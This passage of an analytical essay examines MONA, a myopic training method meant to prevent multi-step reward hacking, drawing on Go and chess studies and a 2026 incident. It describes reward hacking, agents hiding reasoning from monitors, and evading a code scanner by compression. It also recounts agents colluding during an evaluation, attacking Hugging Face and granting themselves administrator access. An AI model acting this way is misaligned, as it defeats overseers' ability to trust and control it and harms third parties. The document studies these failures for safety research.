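This argument is strongest when the overseer has to reconstruct the agent's future actions almost exactly. People can often judge a step with much less information. For example, an engineer can approve a bolt because it meets the specification for a joint, without picturing the rest of the structure. Propaganda that the overseer imagines may also be less persuasive than what the agent would write. Ngo accepted that forecasts might be good enough for useful plans but too rough to reproduce manipulation, though he thought this unlikely for building rockets.

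### Approval after the whole episode

Ngo used the term "semi-myopia" for another compromise, in which the overseer waits until the episode is over and then scores its approval of each step, knowing everything that happened. Training still credits each step only with its own score. In the earlier sacrifice example, an overseer who initially valued the resulting position at 3 could see by the end that it was worth 10 and score the sacrifice accordingly.

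Shah had suggested this as an answer to the complaint that the overseer couldn't see the consequences. Ngo replied that it would also restore the incentive for long-range manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final state is excellent, the overseer will approve of every action in the series, and training will reinforce them all, as ordinary RL would. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should not wait for that many actions before scoring them.

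Semi-myopia can still differ from ordinary RL, because the overseer doesn't have to reward whatever produced a high score. Shah gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person watching would not have approved of. Similarly, an overseer who saw only the office robot's final count would reward it for tipping out cans, but a video of its afternoon would reveal the trick.

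Hindsight can also reveal deception. Ngo noted that if an agent changes its plan a lot when the overseer starts paying closer attention, the original plan may have been manipulative. Hindsight may reduce some single-step hacks too. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal to stop chatbots from flattering users by showing raters the simulated consequences of each reply, but they prefer to use forecasts for approval and to address single-step hacks by other means.

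So semi-myopia is most useful when the overseer can recognise cheating after seeing it. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't. In those cases, a convincing false outcome would mislead the overseer about every step that led to it.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Overseers can also improve by studying play that was once beyond them. Go provides unusually good evidence because professionals have recorded their games for decades, and strong programs can now evaluate the moves.

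*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The study used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

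The players' improvement went beyond memorising good moves. About 40% of the human moves in the data matched the program's choice, but the other 60% also got better after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had diverged from every previously recorded game by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred play.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in earlier games. Before superhuman programs arrived, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower. Players had become more willing to leave familiar sequences early and much better at doing so.

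*Computers and chess masters* reports that after a free Go program was released in early 2017, the quality of players' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Timing alone doesn't prove that such programs caused the improvement, but the article also reports that players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to one, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

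A panel of professionals from 2021 would therefore probably give better approval than a panel from early 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. But according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are on the same scale, a player rated 3,900 would expect to beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600.

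### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

In a smaller study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn specific ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept only patterns that they could teach to an earlier version of the program and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

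Four grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

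Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for unusual moves in general, without understanding the particular ideas.

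In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but after seeing the analysis, called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what it achieved.

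*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that after studying the solutions, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. This counted as a failure in the study, but it may matter less for approval, because the agent proposes the move and the overseer only has to recognise its merits.

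The results probably overstate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The test of whether an idea could be taught to another network removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. The grandmasters therefore saw ideas from less than 2% of the original candidates.

### Whether learning from the past restores the danger

AlphaGo, KataGo and AlphaZero learned from the results of games. When professionals study these programs and later approve of a fifth-line shoulder hit, they pass on something that ordinary RL discovered. It is unclear whether their approval still counts as a forecast.

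If the overseer stops learning before the agent's training begins, Theorem 3.1 still applies. Nothing that happens after a step can change the overseer's approval of that step, so the agent has no incentive to arrange later results. But the overseer may already have learned a bad lesson, for example from an earlier robot's can counts, in which case it will approve of the bin trick from the first day.

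The danger is greater if the overseer keeps learning from the agent being trained. Suppose the robot tips out its bin by chance and the day's count rises. The overseer notices that such days go well and gives tipping more approval the following week. The robot then tips its bin more often, which produces more days that seem to go well. No reward is passed back to earlier actions within an episode, but over many episodes the process reinforces the trick much as ordinary RL would. The Camera Dropbox extension raises the same concern, since it automatically fits approval models to sampled episodes.

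The risk is smaller if the overseer learns why something works. A grandmaster who knows that a pawn move exposes the king can check this on the board. An overseer who asks why the robot's count of collected cans rises after it tips out its bin will find that it is picking up the same cans again. Requiring overseers to understand the cause would therefore exclude many hacks, but also useful knowledge that nobody can explain.

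Move 37 falls on the wrong side of that line, because any feel modern professionals have for such moves comes largely from practice with Go programs. This is harmless in Go, but an intuition learned from a flawed measure of success could be just as strong and lead the overseer to approve of cheating. Learning from past outcomes is safest when the reward was accurate or the overseer can check the lesson independently.

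### Letting the agent explain itself

An agent may be able to give the missing explanation before the overseer scores its step. In the sacrifice example, it would have to persuade the overseer to value the resulting position at more than 6 instead of 3. It could do this by showing the likely continuation, much as AlphaZero's analysis helped the grandmasters.

A false explanation could earn the same reward as a true one. Myopic training would not prevent this, because the explanation and the action can be part of the same step. The problem may get worse as the agent gets better at predicting which arguments will convince the overseer. Debate could help by giving an opponent a reason to expose the error, if the judge can tell which side is right.

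Other protections for approval don't solve this problem. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has an agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer scores the other. If the agent presses a button that adds 10 to every score, the extra 10 goes to the independently chosen action, so on average it doesn't favour pressing the button.

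This method protects against tampering that changes all scores equally, and Uesato and colleagues' experiments in a three-dimensional simulation supported the theory. A persuasive explanation raises the score of one action, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The researchers also assume that the overseer can judge long-term consequences accurately, so their method can protect good forecasts from interference but doesn't improve them.

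### Larger steps and longer private reasoning

A larger step reduces the need for forecasts because more of the consequences occur within the step. If a software agent submits one function at a time, the overseer has to predict whether each function will be useful in the finished program. If the agent writes the whole program before submitting it, the overseer can judge the program directly. The agent can then use an unusual design that would have looked pointless halfway through.

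Private reasoning can make a step much more powerful without giving the agent more contact with the world. A model may consider many plans, look for objections and revise its answer before it acts. In a related point, Ngo distinguished time for the agent from time in the world. He counted debate as myopic even if the debaters learn from the final verdict on a long exchange, because training doesn't reward them for what their arguments later cause in the world.

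Larger steps could recover a lot of foresight in tasks such as proving a theorem, where the agent can do all the work before submitting an answer and a computer can check it. They help less when important evidence comes only from other people or the environment. For example, the overseer still has to forecast the reply to an email, however long the agent thinks before sending it.

Longer reasoning also gives the agent more opportunity to work out how to mislead the overseer within a single step. The overseer could read the reasoning, but the loan summaries show that a text can carry hidden information in its tone. The agents in that experiment had no private reasoning, so the results don't show how MONA would work with models that think at length before acting.

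Farquhar and colleagues note that most environments have a natural step size, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. They recommend keeping each step too small to do unacceptable harm and no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A very long step can be hard to evaluate, even though the environment cannot redirect the agent partway through.

Extending the optimisation horizon over several steps has a similar effect to making each step larger. Suppose a developer divides a 64-turn software task into eight equal blocks and lets each reward count towards earlier turns in the same block. MONA would disconnect all 2,016 pairs of an earlier turn and a later reward, and this change reconnects 224 of them, or one in nine. Training can then discover both useful plans and hacks that start and earn their reward within one block.

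The right step size also depends on how capable the agent is, since a weak agent may be unable to do serious harm even in a long step, while a strongly superhuman one might do serious harm in a short step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the safe limit for a strongly superhuman agent is unknown and could be very restrictive. Larger steps are therefore least dependable for the most capable agents, whose plans people would also find hardest to forecast.

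## When is the lost reward worth giving up?

Losing observed reward matters only if the reward measures what people want. When ordinary RL earns more than MONA, the extra reward may come from good strategies that the overseer failed to foresee, from reward hacking, or from both. In Go, all of it would come from good strategies, because winning is the only goal. In the loan experiment, the extra reward came from using nationality, so the designers lost nothing they wanted by giving it up.

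On most tasks, a developer sees only the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest in their blog post that a high-quality test kept out of training may show when the extra reward isn't genuine. Without such a test, the developer has to decide how much to trust the reward.

### Exact rewards and exact checks

Some goals are much easier to specify than others. Farquhar and colleagues note that winning is clearly defined in chess and fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft. In StarCraft, though, people may assume limits that the rules leave out, such as how many actions a program may take per minute. They consider conversation and general computer use so complex that it is hard to specify a reward that matches the designer's intention.

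Formal mathematics is close to chess in this respect. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If an agent submits a whole proof in one step, MONA and ordinary RL train it the same way. If it builds the proof over many steps, ordinary RL can teach it to start with an odd-looking auxiliary result, because proofs that start this way succeed. A MONA agent would learn this only if the overseer recognized that the auxiliary result was useful. Myopic training would therefore lose some good proofs and offer little protection, since the checker already rejects invalid ones.

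That changes if the agent also chooses what to prove. Suppose a mathematician states a conjecture in ordinary words and the agent must first translate it into formal language. The agent could choose a translation that is easy to prove but means something different, much as the coding agents wrote easy tests. A developer could ask mathematicians to approve the translation, keep later success at the proof from affecting the translation's score, and use ordinary RL for the proof itself. The developer would then give up the benefits of ordinary RL only for the translation, where the reward is unreliable.

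An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own program. It found a flaw in the set-up that gave it access to the original, copied the code and received a positive reward. The copy worked, but the task was meant to teach the agent to write such a library itself. A Go program has no similar opportunity, because the simulated board allows only legal moves.

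So an automatic check on the result is not enough to make ordinary RL the better choice. The agent must also be unable to pass the check in a way that defeats its purpose.

### Weighing unforeseen benefits against hidden harm

Most tasks fall between Go and the loan experiment. For these, Farquhar and colleagues say the choice depends on how much good or harm new strategies could do and how likely training is to find them.

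Suppose a company trains an agent to manage its purchasing. Compared with MONA, ordinary RL would bring in an extra $10 million from good strategies that nobody would have approved of in advance, but it would also raise the chance that the agent learns a harmful strategy from 1% to 5%. (These numbers are invented.) In the table, monitoring is assumed to work equally well under both methods.

| Harm if nobody stops the strategy | Chance that monitoring stops it | Expected harm avoided by MONA | Better choice |
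| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 0% | 0.04 × 100 = $4 million | Ordinary RL |
| $1 billion | 0% | 0.04 × 1,000 = $40 million | MONA |
| $1 billion | 90% | 0.04 × 1,000 × 0.1 = $4 million | Ordinary RL |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.04 × 1,000 × 0.5 = $20 million | MONA |

The first two rows differ only in the size of the possible harm, so the same developer might sensibly use ordinary RL for a video game and MONA for a power grid. The last two rows differ only in how well monitoring works. Good monitoring can make MONA unnecessary even when the possible harm is large, unless agents learn to evade it.

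A real developer would struggle to fill in such a table. The probability of a harmful strategy is especially hard to estimate because the estimate has to cover strategies that people fail to notice.

### What the MONA researchers advised

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought these systems were too weak, and the stakes of using them too low, to justify the lost reward. People could probably still detect reward hacking and patch it before it caused a catastrophe, so they recommended better monitoring first.

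Developers can also restrict what an agent may do. For example, an agent that manages a data centre can act freely within limits that keep the equipment safe, and a computer-using agent can be denied permission to delete files permanently. Farquhar and colleagues consider such limits sensible, but the limits work best when people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any particular result.

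The MONA paper predicts that monitoring will become less reliable as agents improve. In one example, an agent trained to make a profit discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Nobody anticipated this, but a basic scanner for outgoing code would probably catch it. If the developer then trains the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The ransom reinforces the compression because it arrives later in the same episode. Under MONA, the ransom can't reinforce the compression, and the overseer has no reason to prefer compressed code.

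Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which favours the bacteria that resist it. This leads to their main exception for present-day systems, which is that a developer may need MONA if a safety property matters a great deal, the monitor may miss some failures, and even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable. More generally, they advise against using full-horizon RL with a monitor-like reward unless the developer is willing to tolerate hidden reasoning, and the loan experiment supports this advice.

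Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for strongly superhuman agents. People may be unable to detect important kinds of reward hacking by such agents, or to patch them afterwards. An agent that can copy itself might have spread too widely to fix, or might act to prevent a fix. They write that MONA may be necessary in these cases but would not be sufficient, because an agent could still do harm through single-step reward hacking.

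Overseers need experience in giving useful approval, so a developer who first tries MONA in an emergency will probably do it badly. Developers therefore have a reason to run trials on less important models, even while ordinary RL remains the better choice for products.

### Whether a competitive agent would be any safer

In a 2020 essay, Richard Ngo questions whether the protection is worth much, partly because myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. Suppose the overseer scores every action by its true Q, the total reward to expect if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A myopically trained agent then benefits from working out what will happen many steps later, just as an agent trained with ordinary RL does. Both may learn to make long-term plans, including dangerous ones.

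Rohin Shah agreed with this and did not regard short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of myopic training. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy score highest, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. One reason is that power and resources help with almost any long-term goal, so most simple rewards give an agent an incentive to seek them, while a person approves of seeking power only if it seems right to that person.

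Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever they expect to bring in more berries, and gaining power would do that, the overseer will approve of gaining power. Shah answered that someone who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. Ngo responded that if the same person noticed what the agent was doing, they could just as easily penalise it through an ordinary reward.

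In the loan task from the MONA experiments, published five years later, both methods had the same monitor, but only ordinary RL learned to use nationality covertly. So two methods can give different results even when the overseer is equally able to notice bad behaviour under each.

The experiments don't address Ngo's deeper worry, which is that a more competitive overseer would also be more dangerous. To train an agent that can run a company, the overseer would have to approve of acquiring money, staff and influence when these are useful. Another participant thought a dangerous plan would require many separate approvals to go wrong together. Ngo objected that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer judges each action by the same goal. An overseer who consistently undervalues human control, for example, could approve every step in a gradual takeover. MONA protects against plans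 the overseer doesn't understand, but much less against bad plans the overseer mistakenly likes.

### The cost of training and the quality of the result

Hubinger distinguishes two ways a safe method might fail to compete. The first is training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Paying overseers to judge every step makes training more expensive. The second is performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Missing a strategy like Move 37 reduces performance.

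A developer can often improve performance by putting more resources into approval, but Ngo thought the resources needed could be very large. He wrote that AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if its developers had first had to work out why each of its moves was good.

Even routine approval can take a lot of time. Suppose training uses 10,000 episodes of 64 turns each. A developer who rewards only the final result needs 10,000 scores, while a MONA overseer has to give 640,000. At a minute each, those 640,000 scores would take one person about 10,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. An AI overseer would be much faster, but the developer would then have to trust its judgement.

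A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post imagined such an overseer for a computer-using agent. The agent would take a trillion small actions of about 10 tokens each, and three models would debate each action for a total of 10,000 tokens, so the overseer would produce a thousand times as much text as the agent. Shah replied that a person or a single language model could judge an agent of modest ability without a debate. He also recommended much larger steps, of perhaps 100 such actions, which would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 10 if the debates stayed the same length.

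The same reader worried that the agent would learn to impress the judges without getting anything done. Shah thought this unlikely for a weak agent. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, but would then see the mistake and approve of going back. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

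The reader also asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to speculate, but said that no AI company was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. He added that MONA often lowers observed reward, and that developers probably wouldn't want to use it while there was little serious reward hacking. A method that gives up reward to prevent a future problem will look unattractive before the problem arises, so the lack of adoption in early 2025 is weak evidence of how well MONA works.

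Hubinger also points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe in the narrow sense that it doesn't directly cause a disaster, but it leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. The same would be true of a cautious method that gave up so much reward that its users fell far behind. MONA reduces the overall danger only if developers of the most capable agents can use it without falling far behind, or if they agree to accept the lost reward together.

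In the blog post, Farquhar imagines something like such an agreement, in which a coalition supports AI systems that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible, provided people feel confident they can still have the things they want. He calls this a hope and a gamble.

### Can a safer agent learn from experience?

Other researchers think that without opaque strategies, AI would lose much of its value. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. The agents' rewards could be based on measurements such as profit, exam results or a user's heart rate.

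Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) argues that agents would find dangerous ways to raise the measurements they are rewarded for. An agent that has to improve a user's fitness could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Byrnes thinks a short-term reward, such as one for fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but only by giving up the agent's ability to make good long-term plans.

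Byrnes considers MONA "too limiting". Silver and Sutton treat effective strategies that people don't understand as an advantage, while the MONA researchers treat them as a danger. Byrnes believes both are right, because such creative long-term plans make an agent more capable and less safe. He regretfully thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for AI with fully general abilities.

Unlike a reward for the next hour's fitness, however, a MONA overseer could approve of an exercise programme whose benefits take a year to appear, because doctors and coaches know that such programmes work. The method gives up only the long-term plans whose value the overseer can't recognise. The dispute is therefore about how much of the value of advanced AI depends on such plans, which neither Byrnes nor the MONA researchers have measured.

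### Does the 2025 advice still hold?

Shah's remark that there was little serious reward hacking is no longer true of the most capable agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often cheat. They hard-code answers to automated tests, exploit the tests themselves and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes despite instructions not to. In 2025, Byrnes expected companies to correct similar dishonesty in OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas.

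More cheating doesn't automatically strengthen the case for MONA, because some of it, such as hard-coding an answer, takes only one step.

An incident in July 2026 did involve many steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

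The optimisation horizon affects an agent only through training, so it could have mattered here only through habits the agents had already learned. There is some evidence that they had learned bad habits. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the models involved. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased during one of those runs. In one training task, an agent had to set a social-media post to a particular time, but the website had no way to do this. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator access and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, which may have taught it to do similar things.

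In a case like this, ordinary RL lets the final reward reinforce the search that led to it. Under MONA, the search would be rewarded only through an overseer's approval, and an overseer would probably disapprove of an agent giving itself administrator access to edit a post. The final change could still earn its own reward.

Approval could also help with faulty tasks. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that agents can solve every training problem in the intended way. If only success earns a reward, honest attempts at an impossible task get nothing, so training can reinforce only the attempts that cheat. An overseer can instead approve of sensible work even if it doesn't solve the task. The July evaluation contained many faulty tasks. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board.

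MONA might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI notes that a good agent should sometimes find shortcuts, so an overseer might have approved of some of the early probing. Most of the cheating in training involved finding answers on public websites or in a software project's history, which may take very few steps. OpenAI also believes that the agents' improvised communication arose partly from training them to collaborate, and a shorter horizon would not necessarily stop a useful habit from spreading to the wrong setting. Nobody has tested this by retraining these models with MONA.

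The incident weakens one of Ngo's arguments from 2020. He doubted that rewards during training would be an important reason for agents to tamper with the training process, because the agents were unlikely to stumble on a way to do it. OpenAI's agents found flaws in their training environments, received rewards for using them, and learned from this successful interference with their tasks. However, Ngo mainly had in mind agents changing the training algorithm itself, which these agents did not do.

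Other findings support the advice to try monitoring first. OpenAI says the agents reasoned very explicitly about attempts to deceive the grader. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into computer systems also fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. These measures take far fewer resources than having an overseer judge every training step.

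But OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that discourage bad behaviour during training. If these respond to the same signs as OpenAI's monitors, training over a full horizon could teach agents to hide the signs, as happened in the loan experiment. An agent that can break out of a test environment also seems to fit the exception Farquhar and colleagues made in 2025, since even a low rate of disguised failures could be unacceptable.

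The advice against using MONA throughout the training of current systems still seems reasonable, because nobody has shown that it would work well on long, realistic tasks. The case for using it in selected parts of training is much stronger than it was in 2025. The best candidates are tasks where an agent could interfere with its grader or where developers penalise it for setting off a monitor.

### Adoption by developers

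No developer is publicly known to train its main models with MONA, and there is no sign that the MONA researchers have revised their advice. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes stronger isolation, monitoring and reward models for good behaviour, but not shorter optimisation horizons. An independent researcher ran the one known follow-up experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Developers already use a method similar to MONA, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. *MONA three month later* says that the fully myopic version of MONA is approximately the same as RLHF, and that MONA can improve on it by allowing some optimisation of rewards from the environment over a limited horizon. Companies therefore have years of experience with such training, but mostly not on tasks long enough for an agent to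 carry out a multi-step hack.
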